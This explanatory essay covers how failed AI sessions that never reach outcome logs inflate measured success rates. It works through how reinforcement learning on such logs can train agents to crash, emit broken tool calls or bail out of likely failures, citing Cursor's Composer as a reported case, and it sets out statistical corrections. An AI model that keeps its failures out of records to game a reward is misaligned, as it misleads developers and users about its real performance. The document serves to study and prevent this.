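# How a trained AI system can raise its measured success by keeping failed sessions out of the log

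## How failed sessions go missing from outcome logs

Developers increasingly train and judge AI systems on logged outcomes, such as whether a coding agent finished its task, a programmer kept an edit, or a customer's problem went away. Some sessions never log an outcome because the program crashed, time ran out, the user left or the data got lost, and most of those sessions went badly. A success rate that leaves them out is too high. A system trained to raise that rate can also do so by causing more such sessions, without getting better at its work and without anyone intending it.

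Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent runs a command that fills the laptop's memory. The operating system kills the agent's process, and the programmer repairs the test by hand. The session failed, but the only record of the failure may have been in the killed process's memory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns of this in its guide for customers who monitor agents built with its Agent SDK. The underlying program, Claude Code, collects records in a buffer and sends them at intervals, by default every 5 seconds for traces and logs and every 60 seconds for metrics. If the process is killed before it shuts down, any records still in the buffer are lost. Errors in sending are also silent by default. The guide concerns customers' own monitoring data, and training logs may work differently. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* reference,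 Claude Code emits a session count when a session starts, so if a session crashes after a few minutes, the log will usually show that it started but may not show how it ended.

A session is one attempt at a task or one interaction with a user, from start to end. The policy is the rule, here usually a trained model, that decides what the AI system does in each situation. The outcome log is a table that records whether each session succeeded, though some sessions may have no row. The true success rate is the fraction of all started sessions that succeeded. The observed success rate is the fraction of logged sessions that succeeded.

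Suppose 100 sessions start, 60 succeed and 40 fail, and the log receives all the successes but only 20 of the failures. The true success rate is 60%, but the observed rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The logging rate, the share of sessions of a given kind whose outcome reaches the log, is 100% for successes and 50% for failures. The error comes from the difference between these two rates, not from the amount of missing data. If the log had also missed half the successes, more data would be missing, but the observed rate would be 30 out of 50, or 60%.

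### From the device to the analyst's table

Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss*, followed usage data through the systems behind Microsoft's calling application, Skype, and its note-taking application, OneNote. Engineers call such data telemetry, and telemetry loss means that data a program generated, or should have generated, never reached the analysts. In Skype, separate components produce events recording whether a call connected, its sound and picture quality, and the user's rating. Data can be lost at every step as the components produce these events, the device stores them, an uploader sends them when it can, and a server joins them into one row per call.

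The earliest loss happens before anything is written to disk. A phone's operating system may abruptly kill an application after the user switches to another one, and a common logging design makes the loss worse. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for logging, records an operation as a "span" with a start and an end, and it does not let programs export a span until it has ended. Newberg (2024), a co-founder of the mobile monitoring company Embrace, describes customers whose users began a large upload and then switched away, and the operating system killed the application before the upload finished. Embrace saves snapshots of unfinished spans and, after a crash, turns them into failed spans at the next launch. Newberg has a product to sell, but the gap follows from OpenTelemetry's export rule.

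Records that survive this stage wait in a queue of limited size. Under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification, the default queue holds 2,048 spans, and the program drops any new ones while it is full. Skype's uploader sends the events that matter most to the business first and reliably retransmits only those, so the technical details of a session can wait indefinitely behind them. When Gupchup and colleagues raised one important event by one priority level, its loss rate fell by 3.8 percentage points.

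The upload can also fail because the network is poor. An application that shares the connection with a live call has to hold back its telemetry. If an export fails permanently, OpenTelemetry's rule is to drop the whole batch. Larger events can also be lost more often. In a laboratory test at Microsoft, shrinking an event from 24 to 3 kilobytes cut its loss rate from 30% to 4%. An AI agent that works for hours may well produce large records, so any pipeline of this kind would be more likely to lose data from long sessions.

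An event that reaches the server can still be lost when the server joins it with other events from the same session. The server matches Skype's events by a session identifier and a device identifier, so an event goes unmatched if a bug corrupts either one. New events at Microsoft often lost 10% or more of their records, but careful engineering brought the loss below 2% for the events that the company used in experiments. Gupchup and colleagues do not think this kind of loss can be eliminated.

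### Five routes, and why they mostly take failures

Failed sessions can go missing from the log in five ways. In four of them, the outcome never arrives: the session crashes, it times out, the user abandons it, or the event is dropped. In the fifth, the record arrives but analysts delete it under a rule that excludes incomplete records.

A crash is usually a failure, so an outcome that is missing because of a crash is almost by definition a bad one. This loss is also the hardest to repair. Gupchup and colleagues point out that application crashes lose 100% of the data, so the log contains no crashed sessions that could represent the missing ones.

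Timeouts remove slow sessions from the log, and slow sessions tend to be the hard ones. A programmer in the forum thread *OpenTelemetry and timeouts* explains that when the calling program gives up early, the server terminates the process handling the request, so the span for the slow operation is never closed or reported. The programmer complains that these are the traces that matter most. Some of the interrupted work would have succeeded with more time, so a timeout is weaker evidence of failure than a crash.

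Abandonment is even more ambiguous. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, note that real users often leave mid-task because they are confused or have lost trust in the agent. Language models that play the user in tests rarely leave, so the tests record successes in sessions that a real user would have abandoned. *TRACE* (2026), a system for finding the causes of user dissatisfaction, counts an abrupt end to a session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, with the same full weight as a thumbs-down.

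That is too strong as a general rule, because a satisfied user may also leave silently. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) studied Google searches after which the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. They judged that an ideal results page could have answered between 19% (desktop searches in Japan) and 55% (mobile searches in the United States) of these queries without a click. These figures are upper bounds on good abandonment, and they rest on the researchers' reading of the queries, since nobody asked the users. The researchers also judged that the pages Google actually returned had clearly or possibly met the need for 56% of the answerable desktop queries and 70% of the mobile ones. Users of a chat assistant probably often leave in the same way, because the assistant gives its whole answer in the chat. *Purchase Advice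 and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) found that 49 of 67 shopping conversations had no relevant later message from the user, and that none contained an explicit purchase or abandonment. The paper rightly does not treat this as a conversion rate of zero.

A weak connection that ruins a call can also stop its record from uploading, so dropped events bias the log in a way that random loss would not. Gupchup and colleagues found that most data loss at Skype was associated with poor experiences, so they filled in missing quality scores with values from the worst tenth of the range. Long, productive sessions can also lose events when their queues overflow.

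A rule that deletes incomplete runs may be sensible in a study of how agents behave, but it is risky when calculating a success rate. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in a terminal, excluded incomplete runs. Of the 1,869 runs in its final design, 75 were unavailable because execution had failed, and 610 of the other 1,794 succeeded. The observed success rate is 34.0%, which falls to 32.6% if all 75 lost runs count as failures. The gap is small because few runs were lost. A requirement on users can have the same effect as a deletion rule. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 coding-agent sessions that includes those ending in error, criticises an earlier dataset, SWE-chat, for which developers had to install a logging tool and commit its checkpoints to their project. People seldom commit failed work, so the sample leans towards success.

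A missing rating does not always mean a bad session, and the best evidence for this comes from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected over 36,000 sessions and asked users to rate the agent's work, but only about 5% of interactions received a rating. The researchers compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, including the agent's errors and the user's mood. The only more than slight difference was that users who gave ratings wrote more messages. Users who gave no rating therefore seem to have had much the same experience as those who did. However, the comparison includes only sessions whose records survived, so its result can't be extended to sessions that lost both their record and their rating.

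### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Whether an analyst can safely ignore missing outcomes depends on why they are missing. The standard classification goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out conditions for ignoring the process that causes data to be missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the three categories in their usual form.

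Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing. This would be true of an assistant's log if the company kept a random tenth of all sessions to save storage. The analyst would have fewer sessions to work with, but the success rate among them would still be right on average.

Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing is the same within groups defined by the observed data but differs between them. Suppose a fifth of outcomes from old phones are missing and a twentieth from new phones, but failures and successes on the same model go missing equally often. If the log records the phone's model at the start of every session, the analyst can compute a success rate for each model and weight it by the number of sessions started on that model.

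Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing still depends on that value after the analyst has accounted for everything observed. This happens if an assistant's failing sessions crash more often than its successful ones on the same phone and the same kind of task. The textbook's parallel is a scale that fails more often when weighing heavier objects. The pattern is hard to detect because the values that would reveal it are missing.

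In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain that writers have used this term inconsistently. Gupchup and colleagues, for example, use it for loss that is independent of the outcome and of the product version, which is much closer to Rubin's "completely at random".

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only the members that remain available to observe. *Page Weight Matters*, by a former web developer at YouTube, gives an example. The developer cut the video page from as much as 1.2 megabytes to 98 kilobytes, and the average loading time went up. In regions with slow connections, the old page had taken more than twenty minutes to load, so people there had not used the site. The lighter page loaded in a little over two minutes, so these viewers started using the site, and their slow loading times raised the average even though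 the page had improved. Similarly, a worse AI system can look better if its failed sessions are missing from the log.

### Logged outcomes as reward

In reinforcement learning, the outcome log also shapes the policy. The policy generates many sessions, called rollouts, and each receives a numerical score, called the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple case from code completion, in which the editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass. If the editor crashed within those ten seconds, it would presumably send neither report. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial version at Cursor, a code editor company that turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can ship a retrained model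 as often as every five hours.

Training compares each reward with a baseline, which is often the average reward of similar rollouts. The difference is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether training makes the behaviour more or less likely. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0 and the baseline is 0.6, a success has an advantage of +0.4 and a failure has one of −0.6. Masking a rollout means leaving it out of the update, so training neither rewards nor punishes it. Engineers reasonably mask rollouts that a broken server interrupted. But when a rollout is heading for failure, being masked is a milder result than an advantage of −0.6, and Composer learned to exploit this kind of exclusion by emitting broken tool calls.

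### Loss from the world and loss from the policy

Some sessions go missing from the log because a train enters a tunnel, a battery dies or a data centre goes down. Such losses may remove a larger share of failures than of successes, which inflates the observed success rate. But the policy with the higher true success rate still has the higher observed rate if every policy has the same logging rate for successes and the same logging rate for failures.

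Ranking policies by observed success rate can fail when a policy influences which outcomes are lost. Suppose the policy from the earlier example, with a true rate of 60% and an observed rate of 75%, is compared with a second policy that succeeds in only 50 of 100 sessions. If the second policy's failures tend to end in crashes, so that only 10 of its 50 failures reach the log, its observed rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%. The worse policy ranks higher, and training on the observed rate would push towards it. Missing data is policy-dependent when its frequency changes with the behaviour of the policy being measured.

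This distinction differs from Rubin's. A policy that crashed equally often in good and bad sessions would shrink the log without changing the observed success rate. Missingness can also depend on the policy without any crashes. In the OpenHands study, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned different models to conversations, and among rated sessions, those with GPT-5 contained 32% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers interpret this as a sign that users often gave up earlier. People who write more are also more likely to leave a rating, so changing the model could plausibly change which sessions get rated.

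Many lost sessions have causes of both kinds. In the opening example, the laptop had too little memory for the command, but the coding agent chose that command. On the same laptop, a policy that ran the tests one file at a time might still have failed to repair the code, but left a record of the failure.

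## Theory: why training on logged outcomes can reward not logging

A short formula gives the effect of lost sessions on the observed success rate. Let V be the true success rate, r1 the logging rate of successes and r0 the logging rate of failures. Of all the sessions that start, a share V·r1 succeed and reach the log, and a share (1 − V)·r0 fail and reach the log. The observed success rate, S, is therefore:

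S = V·r1 / (V·r1 + (1 − V)·r0)

If r1 and r0 are equal, they cancel and S equals V. If no failures are logged, S is 100% for any policy that sometimes succeeds. The derivations and worked examples in this section are original, and their numbers are invented.

Suppose three policies each log 98% of their successes but differ in how many of their failures they log.

| Policy | True success rate (V) | Failures logged (r0) | Logged successes per 1,000 sessions | Logged failures per 1,000 sessions | Observed success rate (S) |
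|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 588 | 320 | 64.8% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 588 | 160 | 78.6% |
| C | 55% | 30% | 539 | 135 | 80.0% |

Policies A and B fail equally often, but B scores almost 14 points higher because half as many of its failures reach the log. Policy C fails in 50 more sessions per thousand than either of them but has the highest score.

Dividing S by 1 − S gives S/(1 − S) = V/(1 − V) × r1/r0, so the measured odds of success are the true odds multiplied by r1/r0, the ratio of the logging rates for successes and failures. This ratio is about 1.2 for A and 3.3 for C. A policy with C's logging rates would outrank A if its true success rate were above 36%.

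A policy also gains more from losing failures when more of them are already missing from the log. Lowering r0 by one percentage point raises S about as much as raising V by V(1 − V)/r0 points, which is 0.3 points for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) sets up the problem more generally, for a series of decisions. The probability that the reward at a given step is observed may depend on the current situation, the action taken and the reward itself. In the formula for S, it depends only on the reward. A policy can change its own logging rates when this probability depends on the action.

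### The pressure inside a session

Training makes many small changes to the probabilities of a policy's actions rather than choosing between finished policies. The same incentive appears in another form in these changes.

A coding agent halfway through a repair will succeed with probability p if it continues until an outcome is recorded. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is b, so finishing has an advantage of 1 − b with probability p and −b with probability 1 − p. The average is p(1 − b) − (1 − p)b, which simplifies to p − b. A masked session has an advantage of 0, so training favours avoiding a record whenever p is below b.

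If the baseline is 0.6 and a rollout has a 20% chance of success, finishing it has an expected advantage of −0.4, while masking it gives an advantage of 0. A rollout whose reward equaled the baseline would also have an advantage of 0, so masking in effect gives a rollout that was likely to fail a reward of 0.6.

Training never directly reinforces whatever caused a masked rollout to drop out. It makes carrying on less likely, and because the probabilities must sum to one, the alternatives become more likely. If the policy can only carry on or do something that gets the session dropped, and it does the latter with probability d, the expected update to the log-odds of dropping is proportional to d(1 − d)(b − p). With the numbers above, the update is about 25 times larger when the policy drops half of such sessions than when it drops 1% of them, so the habit would start slowly and then speed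 up.

This requires no intention. The policy only needs inputs that differ between promising and unpromising situations, such as a run of failed tests on the screen. It does not need a representation of the log, and the calculation contains no term for a goal or a belief. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "deliberately" emitted broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, but by this calculation, training would produce the same pattern from accidental errors.

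### Three ways to treat a dropped rollout

The value of b depends on what the trainer does with dropped rollouts. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy attempts the same task several times and the group's average reward is the baseline. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual formula for a rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The example below omits the division because it scales every advantage in a group by the same positive number and so never changes a sign.

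Suppose a group has eight rollouts, of which three succeed, three fail and two drop out without an outcome.

| Treatment of the two dropped rollouts | Group mean | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each dropped rollout | Sum over the six survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed before scoring | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scored 0, then masked | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | +0.75 |
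| Scored 0 and kept | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | +0.75 |

If the trainer removes the two dropped rollouts before scoring, the survivors' advantages sum to 0. If it scores the dropped rollouts 0 but masks them from the update, they lower the group mean, and the survivors' advantages sum to 0.75. In both cases, a failure is worse than a drop. If the trainer scores the dropped rollouts 0 and keeps them in the update, they receive −0.75 in total, so the whole group sums to 0 and a drop is as bad as a failure.

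Developers use all three. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a model for chip design and GPU code, removes a rollout before scoring if the automatic checker still has no verdict after retrying. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains agents to do web research, gives a small negative reward to a rollout that runs out of tokens or turns, then masks the rollout. The reward counts towards the group mean, but the rollout itself contributes nothing to the update.

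In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) treat failed rollouts in two ways for an agent that operates everyday applications by writing code. If the agent causes the failure, for example with an infinite loop, the rollout scores 0 and stays in the group. If the server reports that the fault was on its side, they discard the rollout before scoring, because a crash the agent had no part in would otherwise count as a failure and distort the mean. This is sound as long as the fault is attributed correctly, which is a hard engineering problem. They acknowledge that blaming the server for a fault the agent caused would bias the group's scores upward.

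Scoring a dropped session as 0 treats it as a failure only because failures here also score 0. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. On that scale, a reward of 0 would equal the expected reward from an even chance of success, so a policy with a lower chance would get a higher expected reward by dropping the session.

### What each treatment trains for

Gholipour et al. (2026) warn in their survey of 80 methods, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that changing which rollouts enter the update can change the effective training distribution. When rollouts are removed before scoring, we can work out what training increases.

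For a single task, let N be the share of all rollouts that log a success and D the share that log any outcome, so the observed success rate is S = N/D. A small change in the policy changes S by (ΔN − S·ΔD)/D. A logged success counts towards both N and D, so its weight in the numerator is 1 − S. A logged failure counts only towards D and has a weight of −S, and a dropped rollout has a weight of 0. In a large group, the mean reward of the logged rollouts is S, so these weights equal the advantages assigned when dropped rollouts are removed before scoring. Removing them therefore trains the policy to raise its observed success rate on each task, whether or not its true success rate rises.

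Keeping dropped rollouts and scoring them 0 trains the policy to raise N, the share of started sessions that logged a success. Policies A and B tie on N at 58.8%, and policy C comes last at 53.9%. N slightly understates the true success rate because it counts the few successes that went missing as failures. Statisticians make the same assumption about missing outcomes when they calculate the lower end of worst-case bounds.

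Another approach is to define the objective so that it includes unseen outcomes. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies agents that can't always observe their reward. The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of the actual rewards, observed or not, plus any reward or penalty attached to the monitoring. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can press a button to switch monitoring on, but incurs a penalty for it. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and walk to the reward, which counts even though the agent never sees it. By the same logic, an unseen failure would still count as a failure, so hiding it would gain nothing. But a trainer who has only the log would need some way to estimate the rewards missing from it.

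### Avoiding whole tasks and bailing out midway

A baseline that covers many tasks creates pressure to avoid the hard ones. If the baseline is 0.6 and a task has a success rate of 5%, attempting it has an expected advantage of −0.55, while crashing immediately has an advantage of 0. Excluding dropped rollouts before scoring removes this pressure if each group contains only rollouts of the same task. The baseline for the hard task is then about 0.05, which matches its success rate. The survivors' advantages sum to 0 at any level of difficulty, as they did in the group of eight, so crashing immediately gains nothing.

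That protection covers only the training update. A developer who compares versions by a success rate pooled over all tasks would still favour a version that crashed on the hard tasks.

It also doesn't stop the policy from quitting midway, because by then the situation contains information that wasn't there at the start. Suppose that halfway through a task the policy is equally likely to be in a good position with a 90% chance of success, a middling one with 50%, or a bad one with 10%. If it always finishes, its true and observed success rates are both 50%.

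When dropped rollouts are removed before scoring, the bad position is below the baseline of 0.5, so training reinforces bailing out of it. Once those sessions are gone, the baseline rises to 0.7, the mean of the remaining sessions. The middling position, which had been level with the baseline, is now well below it, so training reinforces bailing out there too. Eventually only the sessions in the good position finish. The observed success rate has then risen from 50% to 90%, while the true rate has fallen from 50% to 30%.

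If the trainer scores the dropped rollouts 0 before masking them, the policy stops getting worse sooner. It still learns to bail out of the bad position, but the baseline then falls to 0.47 instead of rising, so the middling position's success rate stays above it. The policy ends with a true success rate of 47% and an observed rate of 70%. If the trainer keeps the dropped rollouts in the update, bailing out has an advantage of −b and finishing has an advantage of p − b, so finishing is better whenever there is any chance of success.

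Removing failures before scoring also leaves training with no way to correct the policy afterwards. Once every failure is removed, the remaining sessions are all successes, so their mean reward is 1 and every advantage is 0. Pu and colleagues note that a group reduced to a single kind of outcome produces no gradient, the signal training uses to change the policy.

*EmbodyAgent* (2026) trains a model to control a simulated robot arm by writing short programs. If a failed rollout has accumulated more than a million tokens of context, the trainer rejects it, samples a replacement and recomputes the group's advantages. This rule saves memory and applies only to failures. In principle, a rollout heading for failure would avoid a negative advantage by growing past the limit. There is no sign that this happened. During reinforcement learning, the median number of model calls per test episode fell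 from 36 to 11, and success on 100 held-out starting positions rose from 14 to 84 in a test that excluded nothing.

### Experiments with a safe way out

Two experiments come close to testing the p-below-b condition. In both, the model can avoid failing by taking an openly recorded option that earns a fixed reward. Masking, by contrast, has the same effect as giving a dropped rollout a reward equal to the current baseline.

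Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small policy to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and reaching an easily accessible safe square earned a reward in between. When the safe square was worth 0.4, both GRPO and a related method trained the policy to go there every time within a few training steps. With the related method, a value of 0.1 drove visits to the safe square towards zero, while every tested value of 0.3 or more made the policy stop attempting the maze. They found that the related method could learn a useful policy when the safe square was worth less than the policy's current success rate.

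When a trainer removes dropped rollouts before scoring, the implied reward for dropping out equals the observed success rate on the task. It is never lower than that rate, so this treatment is at the edge of the range that worked in the maze.

According to the same study, such a collapse tends to last because the gradient shrinks as a policy comes closer to always choosing one outcome, in proportion to the probability left on the others. A policy that almost always chooses the safe option therefore gets almost no signal to try the task again, even if trying would now earn more reward.

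Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained language models on multiple-choice medical exam questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward, a, for "I don't know". Abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below (1 + a)/2. The smaller model, Granite, was right a little under half the time, so on an average question abstaining should become the better choice when a is just below 0. Granite abstained on 7% of questions when a was −0.25, on 78% when it was 0 and on all of them when it was 0.3. The stronger model, Qwen, was right about two-thirds of the time before training. It abstained on only 16% of questions when a was 0 and on 41% when it was 0.3.

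Granite's results also reproduce the pattern of policies A and C. When a rose from −0.5 to 0, its accuracy on the questions it answered went up from 49% to about 71%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 49% to 15%. The test had only about 100 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. Unlike a crash that leaves no record, an honest "I don't know" is often better for the user than a wrong answer, and readers can count the abstentions in the results. The two experiments do support the claim that training can quickly produce a policy that avoids an outcome when avoiding it is worth more than the expected result of trying.

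### When the effect does not appear

The effect needs a policy that already drops sessions sometimes. In the formula d(1 − d)(b − p), the push toward dropping sessions is close to zero when d is. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, and 0% afterward. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a desirable action. After supervised training without any high-risk cases, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successful example to amplify.

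This is weak protection for an AI agent, because the agent can easily produce broken actions by accident. *SynPlanResearch-R1* trained a model with 4 billion parameters that often collapsed after about 40 steps, producing so many malformed tool calls that training crashed. The paper fixed this by ending any rollout with such calls at once and treating it as a format violation.

A policy that can't influence logging can raise S only by raising V. A model that only answers multiple-choice questions may have no such influence. This is hard to guarantee for an agent that runs code, because Pu and colleagues observe that such an agent can itself cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can.

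Dropping out may also reduce reward elsewhere. If dropping a session reduces some other part of the reward by c, training favours it only when p is below b − c. With a baseline of 0.6, a reduction of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, and a reduction of 0.6 removes the incentive entirely. Some developers go further and make stopping early worse than failing. In *EmbodyAgent*, a failure within the first 50 simulator steps earns −0.2, while a later failure without program errors earns 0, so that the policy doesn't learn to quit early. In experiments on software repair, Pu and colleagues gave −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or a missing patch, and 0 for a patch that failed its tests.

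*DAPO* treats rollouts that run too long more gently. It first masked truncated rollouts, because a fixed penalty could punish sound reasoning for its length alone. Masking alone left overlong rollouts unpenalised, so it then added a penalty that grows from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480.

Some trainers also penalize a policy for moving away from the original model. If the original rarely crashed, this penalty would apply to a new habit of crashing. Pu and colleagues include a small penalty of this kind, but *DAPO*, *iCoder-27B* and *EmbodyAgent* all train without one.

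Sometimes masking breaks the training before any such habit can develop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which masking every truncated rollout left too few others to learn from, and *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that masking led to falling reward and eventually to collapse.

The trainer can directly penalize dropping out only if it knows that the session began. In simulated training, the trainer launches each rollout and can count the ones that never return. In a deployed product, it can do the same only if a record of the start reaches the server before the session fails.

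## Theory: what statistics can recover from missing outcomes

If the server counts every session that starts, an analyst can find upper and lower limits on the true success rate without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Treating every missing session as a failure gives the lowest possible rate, and treating every one as a success gives the highest. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The table gives them for policies A, B and C, whose true success rates are 60%, 60% and 55%.

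| Policy | Missing outcomes per 1,000 sessions | Observed success rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 64.8% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| B | 252 | 78.6% | 58.8% | 84.0% |
| C | 326 | 80.0% | 53.9% | 86.5% |

The lower bound equals N, the share of started sessions that logged a success, so it again ranks C last, and a policy can't raise it by keeping failures out of the log. The upper bound is 100% minus the share of started sessions that logged a failure, so every failure missing from the log raises it. An analyst who reports the midpoint as a compromise keeps half of that incentive.

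The bounds alone don't prove that C is worse, because they allow C's true rate to be anywhere from 14.1 points below A's to 27.7 points above it. If A's and C's missing sessions succeeded at the same rate, C would be the better policy only when that rate was above 21%. The developer could check this by asking users how a random sample of the missing sessions ended, although some users wouldn't answer.

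We can narrow the range with the mild assumption that failures are at least as likely to go missing as successes. The missing sessions then can't have a higher success rate than the logged ones, so the observed rate becomes the upper bound. C's range becomes 53.9–80.0% and A's becomes 58.8–64.8%, so the two still overlap. Gupchup and colleagues applied similar reasoning at Microsoft when they simulated the best and worst cases for lost telemetry.

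### Weighting by the chance of being logged

To get a single number instead of a range, the analyst has to assume something about why outcomes go missing. Inverse-probability weighting assumes that the recorded features of a session explain its chance of being logged. Each logged session then stands in for similar sessions that went missing:

estimated V = (1/n) × Σ Oᵢ·Yᵢ / π(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of sessions started, Oᵢ is 1 if the outcome of session i reached the log and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. π(xᵢ) is the probability that the outcome of a session with recorded features xᵢ reaches the log. If a fifth of outcomes from old phones are missing, each logged success on an old phone counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, successes.

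Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* that the estimate becomes unstable if some of these logging probabilities are small or imprecise. They also describe a "doubly robust" version that combines the weights with a prediction of each outcome. This version is correct in large samples if either the logging probabilities or the predictions are correct.

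Neither version works if logging depends on the outcome itself. Policy C logs 67.4% of its sessions. If the log has no features that distinguish sessions, every success gets a weight of 1/0.674, and the estimate is 80.0%, the same as the observed rate. C logs 98% of its successes, so the right weight is 1/0.98, which gives the true rate of 55%.

An analyst can't get that 98% from the log. A policy that succeeded in 80% of its sessions and lost about a third of all outcomes at random would leave the same 539 successes and 135 failures. Every true rate between C's two bounds fits these counts with some pair of logging rates, and a longer log of the same kind wouldn't help. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the problem can be unsolvable without extra information, even if the analyst knows the mathematical form of both the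 outcome and dropout models.

### Selection models and shadow variables

The economist James Heckman developed a selection model in the 1970s that treats the outcome and its recording together. A standard application is wages, which analysts see only for people who have jobs. One equation predicts the outcome from features x, and another predicts whether it gets recorded from features z. Each has an error term for causes that nobody measured, and the model assumes that the two errors follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average outcome among recorded cases is then:

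xβ + ρσ·λ(zγ), where λ(a) = φ(a)/Φ(a)

The coefficients β and γ belong to the outcome and selection equations respectively, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome's error, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution functions of the standard normal distribution. The analyst first estimates γ using data on which cases were recorded, then computes λ for each case and adds it as a predictor of the outcome. This separates the effect of x from the effect of selection. When the outcome is success or failure, analysts use a version in which both equations predict a yes-or-no result.

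The model is most credible if some variable changes the chance of recording but doesn't affect the outcome. The developer of a coding agent could create such a variable by randomly choosing whether each session sends its records immediately or once a minute. Without one, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of normal errors. The random choice would also tighten the worst-case bounds. The true success rate should be the same in both groups, so the bounds from the group that loses fewer outcomes apply to both.

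A shadow variable is related to the outcome but, once the outcome is known, gives no further information about whether the outcome was logged. Wang and colleagues take an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, and whether they did may have depended on what they thought of the child. The parents' reports should correlate strongly with the teachers' assessments but, given a teacher's own view of the child, probably didn't affect whether the teacher responded.

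Suppose a code-hosting server, separate from the coding agent, records whether the programmer undoes the agent's changes within a day. For policy C, programmers undo the changes after 10% of logged successes and 60% of logged failures. They also undo them after 190 of the 326 sessions without an outcome, or 58.3%. If the 10% and 60% rates also hold for successes and failures among the missing sessions, the share q of missing sessions that succeeded satisfies 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.583. This gives a q of about 3.4%, or 11 sessions. Adding them to the 539 logged successes gives 550 out of 1,000, which is C's true success rate.

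The same calculation goes wrong if crashes affect the shadow variable. An agent that crashes before saving its changes leaves the programmer nothing to undo. If programmers undo the changes after only 30% of the lost failures, the missing sessions include about 96 undos instead of 190. The calculation then gives 200 missing successes instead of 11 and a success rate of 74%, an error that can't be detected from the log.

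### Learning which action is best when rewards go missing

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns from the rewards which one is best. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, T, but not if regret grows in proportion to T, because the agent then keeps choosing worse actions.

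Guinet, Amin and Jaillet (2023), in *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship*, give each action its own probability, pₐ, that the agent sees the reward, regardless of the reward's size. They study a common family of algorithms that choose the action with the highest plausible reward, given the uncertainty so far. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(d·T), where d is the sum of 1/pₐ over all actions. Ten actions whose rewards appear half the time are therefore about as hard to learn as twenty whose rewards always appear. The missing rewards slow learning but don't bias the reward estimates, for the same reason that equal logging rates cancel in the formula for the observed success rate.

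*Contextual Bandit with Missing Rewards* (Bouneffouf, Upadhyay and Khazaeni, 2020) replaces each missing reward with the average reward from similar situations. With half of the rewards missing, this raised accuracy from 82% to as much as 90% on a dataset of internet advertisements. On a dataset of forest types, it lowered accuracy from 88% to between 84% and 86%. If crashed sessions fail more often than logged ones in similar situations, the rewards this method fills in would be too high.

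Mahrooghi and colleagues allow the chance that a reward is missing to be related to the reward itself. In one version, an auxiliary variable, such as how long a user stays on a page, fully explains the relation. Their algorithm computes the average logged reward at each value of this variable, then weights the averages by how often each value occurs, counting rounds whose reward is missing. Its regret grows roughly as √T, whereas any algorithm that ignores the variable has regret proportional to T in the worst case. In a simulation with ten actions, whose rewards each had an 80% to 100% chance of being observed, a standard algorithm's regret still grew almost in proportion to T.

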